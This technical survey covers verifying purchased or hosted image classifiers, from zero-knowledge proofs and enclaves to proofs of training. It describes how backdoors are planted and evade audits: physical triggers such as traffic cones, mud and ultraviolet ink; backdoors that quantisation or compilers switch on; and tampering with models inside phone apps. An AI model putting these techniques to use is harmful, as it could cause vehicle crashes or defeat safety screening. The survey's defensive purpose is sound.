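In *HAPI* (2022), a later dataset covering 2020 to 2022, Amazon's sentiment analysis service changed about 10% of its answers on a set of film reviews, while its accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. If each review is either positive or negative, every changed answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, with roughly 5.5% of answers changing in one direction and 4.5% in the other. A buyer should therefore track each type of error separately, as *Did the Model Change?* recommends. For example, a road-sign classifier could become more accurate overall while labelling more stop signs as speed-limit signs.

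Repeated testing takes just one query and one label per image, and the buyer has to trust only the labelers. But it only shows how the server classified the images tested.

### Statistical tests for substitution

A buyer can also compare the overall pattern of a service's outputs with a reference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines such tests for language models. A provider can evade some of them by substituting another model on randomly chosen requests, recognising standard test questions, or returning less information. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to its words gives stronger evidence than comparing the words alone, but the provider must reveal those probabilities.

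The provider's best strategy is to use the substitute for only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. *API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on this case, again for language models. An honest provider may run the right model with different settings from the auditor's, which can cause false alarms. A test therefore meets the paper's standard only if its false-alarm rate is at most 10% for every honest service in the evaluation. At that rate, a buyer who tested monthly could still expect about one false alarm a year.

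Similar tests could work for image classifiers whose providers return output scores. But the buyer of a hosted classifier has no trusted copy to compare it with, only records from the acceptance test. These can show that the model has changed since then, but not that it was clean at the start. The tests are also better suited to catching a provider that wants to save money than one that wants to alter ten answers a year.

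### Committing to one model

Cryptography can turn a hosted classifier back into a fixed function. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the weights θ and a random number r:

c = Commit(θ, r)

The string c reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider can't feasibly find different weights that match it. For each image x, the server then returns a label y and a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof shows that the provider knows weights that match c and give the label y for x, without revealing those weights.

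If the proof is valid, the answer can't depend on the customer, the time or earlier queries, so the guarantees of smoothing and masking apply again. The buyer also notices whenever the provider replaces the model, because a new model needs a new commitment. But all customers have to see the same commitment c, or the provider could commit to a different model for each.

Many of these proofs use a protocol called *sumcheck*, which suits neural networks because most of their computation is adding up products. Suppose the provider claims that the values of h(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab add up to 11 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

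1. The provider adds up the cases for b only and sends the result, 2 + 7a. The buyer checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The buyer picks a random number for a, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the provider now has to show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 37. It sends 11 + 15b, and the buyer checks that 11 + 26 = 37.
3. The buyer picks a random number for b, say 4. The formula gives 71, and the buyer checks that h(5, 4) is 71.

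If the provider claims that the sum is 12, it has to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the buyer's random number. The provider then has to defend another false claim, which the last check exposes. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so 30 rounds cover about a billion terms.

In a real proof, the last check involves the secret weights. The provider reveals one value calculated from them and proves that it is consistent with the commitment. The two sides work through the network layer by layer, from the output back to the image. For non-linear steps, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

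### What a proof costs for an image classifier

Proving an answer takes much longer than calculating it. The provider has to convert the network to whole-number arithmetic and account for every intermediate value. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) proved answers from ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 pixel photos, using a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory. The conversion lowered the network's accuracy from 76.5% to 76.0%.

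*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits the proof into as many as five parts, which a 192-core machine works on at the same time. The provider commits to the values at each join, so each part has to start with the values the previous one ended with. This cut the proving time for the VGG-16 network from 67 seconds to 20.6.

| Source | Classifier | Time to prove one answer | Proof size | Time to check |
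|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 6,270 seconds | 85 KB | 63 seconds |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | AlexNet | 9.8 seconds | 734 KB | 1.2 milliseconds |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | VGG-16 | 20.6 seconds | 1,046 KB | 0.8 milliseconds |

Other systems are faster on VGG-16. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports 12.6 seconds, about ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor. The company Polyhedra advertises about 2.2 seconds on a single processor core for CIFAR-10 photos. Those photos are 32 × 32 pixels, so they have 1/49 as many pixels as the photos in the ResNet-50 test.

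At 20.6 seconds per photo, an app for selling second-hand goods with 100,000 uploads a day would keep 24 of the 192-core machines busy. Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies would take one machine almost six hours per photo. Even a two-second delay is too long for a car that has to recognize road signs.

The buyer could save money by having the provider sign every answer and later asking for proofs of a random 1% of them. If the provider had altered 500 answers, this would have about a 99% chance of exposing it, but the chance would be only 1% if it had altered a single answer. The buyer could also ask for a proof whenever somebody disputes an answer.

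Proving times may fall quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a vendor that reports proving 53 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for a 31-billion-parameter language model on one graphics processor. ResNet-50 does roughly an eighth as much arithmetic per photo as such a model does per token. It therefore seems plausible that an image classifier's output could be proved in a fraction of a second, although the two kinds of network have different bottlenecks.

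Faster proofs exist, but they rest on less certain assumptions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the signals inside the network, and the client checks a few paths through it. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the proof was about 3.4 MB. A zero-knowledge proof for the same model took 388 seconds and was 183 KB. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs assume that models with different behaviour also have different internal signals. This assumption is reasonable if the provider substitutes a cheaper model, but less so for a backdoored model built to resemble the honest one.

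Earlier proofs for this type of image classifier reveal the architecture and hide only the weights. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that hides both, but proving is about 30% slower than with a leading earlier method. A buyer worried about backdoors is better off with a proof that reveals the architecture, because the buyer can then look for suspicious connections or a component that might check signatures.

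### Trusted hardware

With trusted hardware, the buyer relies on a chip's signature instead of a mathematical proof. The server runs the classifier in an enclave, and the buyer receives a report signed by the hardware, called an *attestation*. The program in the enclave must also check the fingerprint of the weights before loading them, because the report alone doesn't identify the model.

Running a classifier in an enclave adds little overhead. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested a design by the chip company Arm on several models, including four image classifiers. The enclave increased the number of instructions by at most 22%. They counted instructions in a simulator because no chips with this design were available, so actual running times could differ. If running time also rose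 by 22%, a classifier that takes 10 milliseconds per image would take about 12. The buyer needs only the signed report, not a separate proof for every image.

In exchange, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's software, as Xia and colleagues point out. Hosting makes that trust harder to justify, because the attacker owns the machine. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They also study the opposite case, where the enclave is on the client's device and protects the provider's model. The design therefore fits sealed copies better than hosted classifiers.

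### A valid proof from a backdoored model

Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can show which model ran, but not whether it has a backdoor. A provider can plant a backdoor, commit to the backdoored weights and send a valid proof with every wrong answer. The proof would still help the buyer after an accident, because the provider couldn't deny that its model gave the answer or claim that a repaired version had been running.

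A provider can also prove statements about the committed model, such as its accuracy on a set of test images. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that such a proof can mislead if the provider sees the test images before it commits. They prepared training data so that an honestly trained model scored over 99% on the test images but under 30% on new images from the same source, even though the cryptography worked correctly. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

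Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. For example, the provider could commit to the model before the auditor draws new images. But a backdoored model can still pass, because the new images are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

A proof that no small change to an image can alter its label would be more useful. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs of guarantees about a network rather than a single answer. One proof took 45 seconds for a network that reads digits and has three layers of 20 neurons, which is much smaller than a road-sign classifier. A guarantee about small changes also wouldn't cover a sticker.

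### Checking how the provider trained the model

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied a way to check the result of training in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). An untrusted provider proposes a classifier h. The buyer has some labelled examples, exchanges messages with the provider, and should accept h only if

error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any classifier in an agreed family) + ε

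where ε is a small allowance. This gives the buyer the benchmark that the acceptance test lacks. For one family of classifiers, checking takes far fewer examples than learning. For another, the provider has to choose its own queries to learn the classifier, but the buyer can check the result with random examples. For a third, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. These families are much simpler than modern image networks, and the inequality concerns average error, which a backdoor may leave unchanged.

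A *proof of training* checks the process instead. The provider commits to its data and random numbers and then proves that

θ = Train(data, settings, random numbers)

Such a proof rules out any edit to the weights after training, including the faint spike that Choudhary and colleagues hide in them. It also rules out secret changes to the loss function, if the buyer knows the training program. But it doesn't rule out poisoned data. In the BadNets attack, the provider trains the classifier in the ordinary way on doctored images, so the proof would still be valid.

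Such proofs are also slow. Xia and colleagues list systems that take 17 to 249 seconds per training step for language models, even though the provider trains only a small add-on. For networks with up to 11.2 million parameters, proving that each step followed certain privacy rules took 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core. At those rates, proving one pass through ImageNet's 1.3 million photos would take 5 to 128 days on one core, and training takes many passes.

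### Spot checks on fine-tuning and answers

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) describes a method with less overhead that covers both fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model). The paper is mainly about language models, but its tests include two image networks. The server divides the calculation into blocks, each covering a few layers and, during fine-tuning, a few training steps. It sends the client fingerprints of the values at the edges of each block. The client later picks blocks at random, and an enclave on the server recalculates them.

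If the provider tampers with k blocks and the client checks a share π of all blocks, then

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a client who checks ten has about a 65% chance of detecting it. The client can also concentrate on the blocks where a particular attack would leave traces. For example, poisoned data would affect the blocks that receive the training examples.

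Recording the fingerprints made fine-tuning ViT-Large, one of the image networks, 26% to 71% slower, depending on block size. Checking one block took 9 to 22 seconds. Running all of the fine-tuning inside an enclave took about 31 times as long as normal.

Rounding makes the enclave's results differ slightly from the server's, so the check has to allow a margin of error. With a common 16-bit number format, a provider could sometimes change the model's answer by altering its internal signals within that margin. With 32-bit numbers, the margin can be far smaller than any alteration that worked in the tests.

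### Who chooses the random numbers?

Training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and shuffle the images. Luck and colleagues' formal description makes these numbers part of the provider's private input, so the provider can choose them. The Fourier backdoor from 2022 requires only this choice, so a model containing it could come with a valid proof of training.

The buyer can prevent this by choosing the random numbers jointly with the provider:

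1. The provider commits to its data, its settings and a random string of bits, a.
2. The buyer sends its own random string, b.
3. The provider combines them into s = a ⊕ b, in which a bit is 1 wherever a and b differ. A public algorithm expands s into all the random numbers that training needs.
4. The provider trains the classifier and proves that it used s.

The provider fixes a before it sees b, so s is random as long as b is. The buyer never sees a, so s stays secret. The provider also has to commit to its data before it sees b, or it could choose data to suit s. The buyer shouldn't allow repeated restarts, because each one gives the provider another s to choose from.

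The Fourier backdoor would now require a key that happens to work with honestly drawn features, and there probably isn't one. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would require the provider to find a secret pattern in an honestly drawn table, which appears infeasible.

### Rented computation and bought expertise

These checks work best for a buyer that rents computing power. Such a buyer has its own training images, chooses the architecture and the program, and supplies half of the randomness. It knows what correct training would look like and only needs evidence that the server carried it out.

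The buyer of a ready-made classifier pays for the provider's data and know-how, which the provider wants to keep secret. A proof can show that the classifier was trained on a committed dataset, but not that the labels are correct. An independent auditor could inspect a sample of the committed images, but could easily miss a few doctored ones. If the buyer supplied its own data, architecture and training program, it would be doing the expert's work itself and would need only the provider's machines.

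Fine-tuning falls between these two cases. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the client supplies the training data and settings, and can check that the provider used them. But the client trusts the provider's original model, which is identified only by a fingerprint, so a backdoor already in that model would pass every check.

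## Would such a backdoor work on a phone or in a moving car?

Most published success rates come from image files that researchers edited on a computer. In a product, the accomplice can put the trigger into the picture only in ways the product allows. The classifier may also run in a compressed or compiled form that differs from the one the buyer tested.

### Editing a file or changing a scene

The accomplice can add a trigger by editing the image file (a *digital trigger*) or by changing what the camera sees, for example with a sticker (a *physical trigger*).

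Somebody selling a gun through the second-hand app can alter any pixel of the photo before uploading it, so even a faint overlay is possible. But if the app shrinks and recompresses uploads, it changes the last bits of most colour values, which would destroy a cryptographic signature hidden there. A buyer could deliberately process uploads this way with almost no effort.

When a phone takes a live picture, such as a selfie for an identity check, the trigger normally has to be physical, unless an accomplice owns the phone and can modify it to submit a prepared file instead. On the road, the accomplice usually has no access to the car's camera or computer, so the trigger has to be physical. It also has to work as the distance, angle and light change.

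### Everyday objects as triggers

The most detailed test of physical triggers is on faces. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, both without any trigger and with each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They trained networks to recognise the volunteers and used the BadNets method to make each object a trigger for one person's name.

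When a quarter of the training images showed the trigger, six of the seven objects activated the backdoor in at least 98% of new photos with one type of network, and in 81% to 100% with two others. Earrings, the seventh object, activated it only 69% of the time on the first network and lowered that network's accuracy on ordinary photos from 100% to 92%.

The earrings failed because of their position. A face recogniser relies most on the middle of the face, and when Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings there, their success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. The sunglasses and bandana still worked in photos that were blurred, compressed or noisy enough to noticeably reduce the network's ordinary accuracy.

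A provider wouldn't need to photograph people wearing the object. Networks trained on photos with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in responded about as often to the real objects. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in 60% of the networks with the dot trigger, 30% of those with tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with the tattoos or bandana.

An everyday trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because honest users may wear it too. If a common pair of sunglasses makes the classifier identify every wearer as the same person, customers will soon complain. A buyer could therefore include hats, glasses and scarves in its acceptance test. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that searches for such objects automatically. The true trigger was among the method's five best guesses 74% of the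 time, compared with 56% for simply trying candidates.

### Cones, mud and invisible ink

The BadNets experiment with a Post-it note on a stop sign used a single photograph. Later road studies were more extensive. Many used *lane detection*, in which a network outputs points along each lane boundary instead of a label.

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as a trigger, one upright and one lying beside it, in the next lane near the boundary. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so it was unlikely to occur by accident. They doctored between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images. On images with the cones, the backdoored networks' predicted direction of travel was wrong by an average of 18.5° to 25.7°, depending on the network, compared with 0.8° to 3.1° for clean networks. A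 vehicle that travelled ten metres at 23° off course would end up about four metres to the side, more than the width of a typical lane.

Han and colleagues also put backdoored networks on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and an unmanned ground vehicle, both running off-the-shelf driving software. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into roadside trees. This is the strongest physical evidence so far that a backdoor can affect a whole vehicle. However, Han and colleagues give no success rate for the driving tests, so it isn't clear how reliably the attack works.

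*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger that resembles mud on the road or lens, because a fixed arrangement of cones looks different from every angle. The mud has no set shape, so spots of many shapes can activate the backdoor. Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work for the carmaker Changan, used an image generator to add realistic mud or cones to training photos in the places where the network is most sensitive (*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, 2025). They then took 100 photos of real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night.

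The attack was meant to shift every lane sideways by 60 pixels. Its success rate was 57% on the real photos, compared with 74% on a standard collection of urban driving images. Simulated rain, blur and partly hidden cones reduced the 57% to between 45% and 49%. Liao and colleagues call these drops slight, but the largest is about a fifth of the original rate. The success rate for this attack counts lane points within 20 pixels of a target position, so 57% is not the share of photos on which a car would have left its lane.

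Cones and mud affect every car that passes, but in *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) an accomplice can switch the trigger on for one car and off again. The trigger is a heart painted on a road sign in ink that shows only under an ultraviolet lamp. The backdoor can make the network miss a sign, misclassify it or report a stop sign where there is only a blank board. Yuan, Xu and colleagues took 104 phone photos of a sign 60 centimetres wide, with the phone and lamp five metres away. The attack worked at least 94% of the time on four networks. JPEG compression didn't stop it, because a glowing heart doesn't depend on the exact values of individual pixels.

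These photos were taken at 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day and far dimmer than direct sunlight. The attack succeeded far less often when the camera was more than 20 metres away, because the sign became too small in the image. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it.

*CIS-BA* (2025), a later attack on networks that find and label objects, uses the spatial relationship between objects as the trigger instead of a pattern on one of them. The paper reports success rates near 100% on four real-world videos, and about 5% lower on two others with more extreme angles and longer distances. It puts the distance limit of earlier work at about ten metres. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) proposes attaching a trigger to the back of a parked car or placing it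 on the road surface, but does not test this on a road.

| Study | Trigger | Conditions | Result | Moving vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two traffic cones | Car park and ordinary road | One vehicle hit trees; no success rate for the drives | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | Traffic cones | Four closed roads, day and night | 57%; 45–49% with simulated rain, blur or obstruction | No, photos |
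| Yuan and colleagues | Ink under ultraviolet light | 5 metres, 1,000 lux | At least 94%; sharp fall beyond 20 metres | No, phone photos |
| *CIS-BA* | Relationship between objects | Six videos, varied light, angle and distance | Near 100%; about 5% lower in the hardest videos | Not a driving test |

### From a wrong label to a crash

A driving system rarely acts on a single image. It usually tracks each object over many frames, which removes brief errors. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers the last 20 metres to a sign in 1.4 seconds, or about 43 frames at 30 frames a second. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over 15 of them. If a trigger worked on 30% of frames, independently of one another, the attacker's label would win the vote only 5% of the time. If it worked on 90%, the label would win almost every time, so tracking weakens an unreliable trigger but strengthens a reliable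 one. In practice, neighbouring frames are so similar that the classifier tends to get them wrong together, which makes the vote less useful.

The car can also compare the camera's output with other information. A map may show a stop sign at the junction, but maps go out of date, and at roadworks the car has to rely on its camera. This is partly why traffic cones, which suggest roadworks, are a clever trigger. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, can detect a vehicle that the camera has missed. Neither can read the words on a sign as a camera does, and radar can't detect painted lane markings.

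The planning software, which chooses the car's path, may reject a sudden turn or a route that leaves the road. A driver who is watching can ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard, but has perhaps a second to react if the car suddenly steers into the next lane.

A rough way to combine these layers is

chance of a crash = P(error persists) × P(other sensors and map miss it) × P(planner acts on it) × P(driver doesn't intervene)

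where each probability assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. With invented values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 1,100. The published success rates are closest to the first factor, and none of these studies measures the others.

### When one supplier provides several layers

If the provider also supplies the map and the planner, it can make them all fail on the same trigger. The second and third factors then rise to 1, and the chance of a crash becomes 9%, with only the driver left to prevent it.

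Carmakers buy perception as a sealed product. Mobileye, for example, sells them chips with its own vision software, which locates lanes, signs and other vehicles, but doesn't give them the weights. Tesla used a Mobileye unit, together with a radar, in the first version of its Autopilot system. In May 2016, one of these cars drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. Neither Autopilot nor the driver had braked. The crash shows that several layers can fail at once even without sabotage. Mobileye now also sells a package that combines vision, maps and driving decisions, so a carmaker that buys it relies on one firm for most of the checks.

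Some newer systems merge the layers into a single network that goes from sensor data to driving decisions. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) plants a backdoor in such a system. The trigger is a pattern of movement by nearby cars, such as a car overtaking and then braking, so there is no sticker to find afterwards. All the tests were in simulation, and an attempt to make the trigger work only at 60 miles an hour failed.

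A carmaker can limit the damage by buying the planner or a second sensor system from another firm. That firm's product should be able to stop the car without confirmation from the first supplier's system.

### Models inside phone apps

An Android app is an archive file that anyone can unpack with free tools. The classifier is often a separate file inside it, in a format such as TensorFlow Lite. Other apps download the classifier when they start or keep it in the phone's storage.

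Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, showed that an outsider can add a backdoor to such a file without the data used to train the original model. They train a small second network to spot the trigger, using public photos with pictures of the trigger pasted in. They then insert it into the file, along with a few arithmetic steps that choose between two answers:

output = m · (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) · (original answer)

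Here m is 1 if the small network detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues rejected this two-network design as too easy to notice, but hardly anyone inspects a compiled file inside an app.

Li and colleagues found suitable model files in 116 of 43,507 apps from Google's store. They could alter 54 of these apps without crashing them, including a traffic-sign reader and a payment app with over 100 million downloads. Another 34 were protected against repackaging, for example by a check of the developer's signature. The remaining 28 failed for technical reasons, such as an unfamiliar file format. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, didn't flag any of the altered apps.

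The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the overall accuracy of the trigger detector, including on photos without a trigger. In photos from 30 users, the detector recognised its best trigger, a warning icon on a phone screen, 89.3% of the time, a face mask 73.2% of the time and a handwritten letter T 58.1% of the time. The backdoor added less than two milliseconds to the processing of each image and lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

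The attacker in this study alters an app and persuades others to install it. A dishonest provider can instead put the same component into the model before delivery. A buyer with an open copy can look for the component, and should check the file's signature each time the app starts. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites this work as evidence that models can still be tampered with after they are compiled and distributed.

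If the second-hand app screens photos only on the seller's phone, the seller can modify the app to skip the screening, even if the classifier has no backdoor. The final check should therefore run on a server that the buyer of the classifier controls.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

Phones and cars often run *quantised* networks, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) gives the usual method for b bits, which rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of

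s = (largest weight, ignoring sign) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 1.27 and b = 8, then s = 0.01, so a weight of 0.346 becomes 0.35. In an ordinary network, rounding raises some weights and lowers others, and the changes mostly cancel. For a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, the total typically shifts by about 0.1. But if an attacker chooses weights that all round up by 0.004, the total shifts by 4.

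An attacker can train for this effect with a loss function that rewards the full-precision network for labelling triggered images correctly and the quantised version for giving the attacker's label. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a small white square produced the attacker's label on 9% to 29% of small photos at full precision, where guessing would give about 10%, and on 96% to 100% after quantisation to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack and found success rates above 90% with 8 bits, a milder and more common form of compression. The full-precision network had a clean accuracy of about 83%, the same as a network with an ordinary backdoor.

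*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* found that ordinary backdoors also survive quantisation when a developer converts a network with TensorFlow Lite's tools.

A buyer who scans only the full-precision network may therefore be looking for a backdoor that isn't active yet. The buyer could scan the quantised network instead, but detectors may work less well on it, a problem that *Quantization Blindspots* studies for 8-bit and 4-bit networks. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing these backdoors with task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between sets of weights.

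### Backdoors that a compiler switches on

Even a buyer who keeps full precision usually *compiles* the network, which turns it into a program optimised for a particular chip. The compiler merges and reorders calculations, which can change the result because computers round after every step. With standard 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

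These differences are normally tiny. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared networks before and after compilation and found that the outputs differed by about one millionth or less and that no labels changed on 100 test images. They then built networks that amplify the difference. The trigger pushes a signal inside the network to just below a threshold in the original and just above it in the compiled version. The next step passes on only what exceeds the threshold, so the signal reaches the later layers only in the compiled version. Those layers are trained to give the attacker's label when they receive it.

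The experiments covered six image networks and three unmodified compilers, on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 0.6% to 10.8% of images, about chance. After compilation, it did so on 96.6% to 100%. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images, so a buyer who compared them on its test photos would see almost no difference. Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled networks scores similar to those of clean ones.

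The provider can also target a particular customer. One network had an attack success rate of 99.79% when compiled with PyTorch's compiler for a graphics processor, and about 10.8% in each of five other settings. A reviewer who used a different compiler would not find the backdoor. A buyer could choose its compiler after delivery, but that isn't a reliable defence, because some of the attacks also worked in settings they weren't designed for, and one worked every time in all the settings tested. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) extends this kind of attack to language models.

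Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental versions of this problem in 100 popular models and found triggers in 31. They searched for inputs whose two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the label. These triggers are much weaker than a planted backdoor that works on nearly every image, but they mean that a change of label after compilation doesn't prove sabotage.

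### Testing the version that will run

The buyer should run its acceptance test and its backdoor detectors on the exact file that will go into the phone or car, on the same type of chip and with the same settings, because otherwise a clean result applies to a different program.

This limits which detectors the buyer can use. A compiled network generally lacks the functions needed to calculate gradients, so Neural Cleanse and similar detectors can't run on it directly. Much like the buyer of a sealed copy, the buyer of an open one then needs detectors that work through queries, such as B3D or DeBackdoor. The compiler attack used a small patch in the corner of the image, which is the kind of trigger these detectors are designed to find.

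Comparing the two versions on random inputs is mainly useful for finding honest mistakes. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a statistical test that runs both versions on many random variations of an image to certify that they rarely disagree. It certified 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and reached no conclusion on 19, typically after about 13,000 comparisons per case. With the weights of one layer deliberately changed by 20%, the test rejected the compiled network on 16 of 30 images. But random variations are very unlikely to contain a provider's trigger, so a backdoored network could pass.

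The buyer should record a fingerprint of the tested file and have the product load only that file. Changing the compiler version, compression level or chip produces a new program, which needs its own test. A carmaker that uses three types of chip therefore has three classifiers to test, even if the provider delivered only one set of weights.

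## Has a supplier ever done this, and what does the law require of one?

No commercial provider has been publicly confirmed to have planted a backdoor in a classifier that customers were using. The known examples come from researchers. Even the entry on backdoored phone apps in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an experiment. Suppliers of other products have deceived their customers in similar ways, in one case for decades.

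### How much the lack of cases shows

A backdoor that works as intended causes what look like ordinary mistakes, so nobody reports it as an attack. The AI policy writer Banerjee says sabotage in general also goes unreported, because victims are reluctant to admit that someone compromised their systems and attackers have no reason to publicize it.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that at least one provider has done this, and that if one had, there is a 5% chance that the public would know by now. Since the public knows of no case, the 20% should become

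(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

so the lack of cases is hardly evidence at all. If the public would have found out 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 2.4%. The true figure probably depends on how the provider delivers the classifier. Outsiders can scan an open copy of a popular network for crude backdoors, but hardly anyone can do that with a sealed copy sold to one carmaker.

### Crypto AG

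The closest precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold machines for encrypting messages. Its customers included more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In June 1970 the American CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. They sold machines with deliberately weakened encryption and read the messages that customers sent with them. The BND left in about 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018.

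The arrangement began before the purchase, in 1955, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, made an unwritten agreement with William Friedman, a cryptographer at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Hagelin told the agency how the machines worked and which countries were buying which models. The NSA also wrote some of the instruction manuals, so that users wouldn't set up their machines at full strength.

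This matches the threat model of a malicious provider almost exactly. The machines worked, and a customer who encrypted and decrypted test messages would have found nothing wrong. Only someone with secret knowledge could exploit the weakness. Most of the company's staff didn't know about it either. Iran arrested its top salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and interrogated him for nine months, but he didn't know the machines were rigged.

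Suspicion alone did little to stop the operation. In 1986 President Reagan announced on television that the United States had intercepted Libyan diplomatic messages, which raised suspicions about Crypto AG's machines. In 1994 journalists interviewed former employees and concluded that the company had rigged its products. Crypto AG called this "pure invention" and stayed in business for another 24 years. In 2020 reporters revealed who had owned it.

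A classifier backdoor is riskier for the attacker than one used to read somebody's messages. Reading messages leaves no trace on the victim's machine, but a classifier has to give a wrong answer every time an accomplice uses the backdoor, and those answers may stay in the buyer's logs for years.

### Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The software checked inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. A laboratory test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and nobody steers. When the software detected a test, the car ran its pollution controls properly. On the road it cut them back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.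 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

A provider that hosts a classifier could do the same thing by answering honestly until the buyer's acceptance test is over. But Volkswagen's software broke the emissions limit in normal use and met it only when it detected a particular pattern, which is the reverse of a backdoor and much easier to catch. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment into a few cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35. Repeated tests on fresh images could similarly expose a hosted classifier that got worse after the sale, but not one that fails only on a trigger.

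Volkswagen's cheating went on for about six years, even though the company had a famous brand and a lot to lose. It eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

### Why most providers wouldn't do it

A provider that thinks only about money should plant a backdoor only if

gain > (chance of being caught) × (loss if caught)

A provider worth $500 million that would go out of business if exposed faces an expected loss of $10 million even at a 2% chance of exposure. If it charged gun sellers $100 for each photo it got past a second-hand app's filter, it would need 100,000 sales to cover that loss. Each customer could also talk to the police, which would push the chance of exposure above 2%.

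A provider that wants to harm its customers also has easier ways to do it. If the classifier comes with a software library, the provider can put ordinary malicious code into an update. Other attackers can do this too. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* describes malware called Miasma that planted its payload directly in repositories of code Microsoft publishes for other developers. The attack required no knowledge of neural networks.

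These are good reasons to think that backdoored classifiers are rare. But backdoors are also harder to recognise than ordinary malicious code, which leaves little doubt about its purpose once found, while a wrong label on a stop sign has many innocent explanations. A buyer who receives only a file of weights and runs it with its own software has also blocked the easier attack through code, so the weights become the provider's main means of attack.

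The calculation also assumes that the person who decides on the attack bears the loss. An employee who takes a bribe risks being fired and perhaps imprisoned, but not losing the $500 million. An intelligence service that owns or pressures a provider may hardly care about the company's profits. Crypto AG shows that governments are willing to use a provider this way and can keep doing so for a very long time.

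### Providers that don't know

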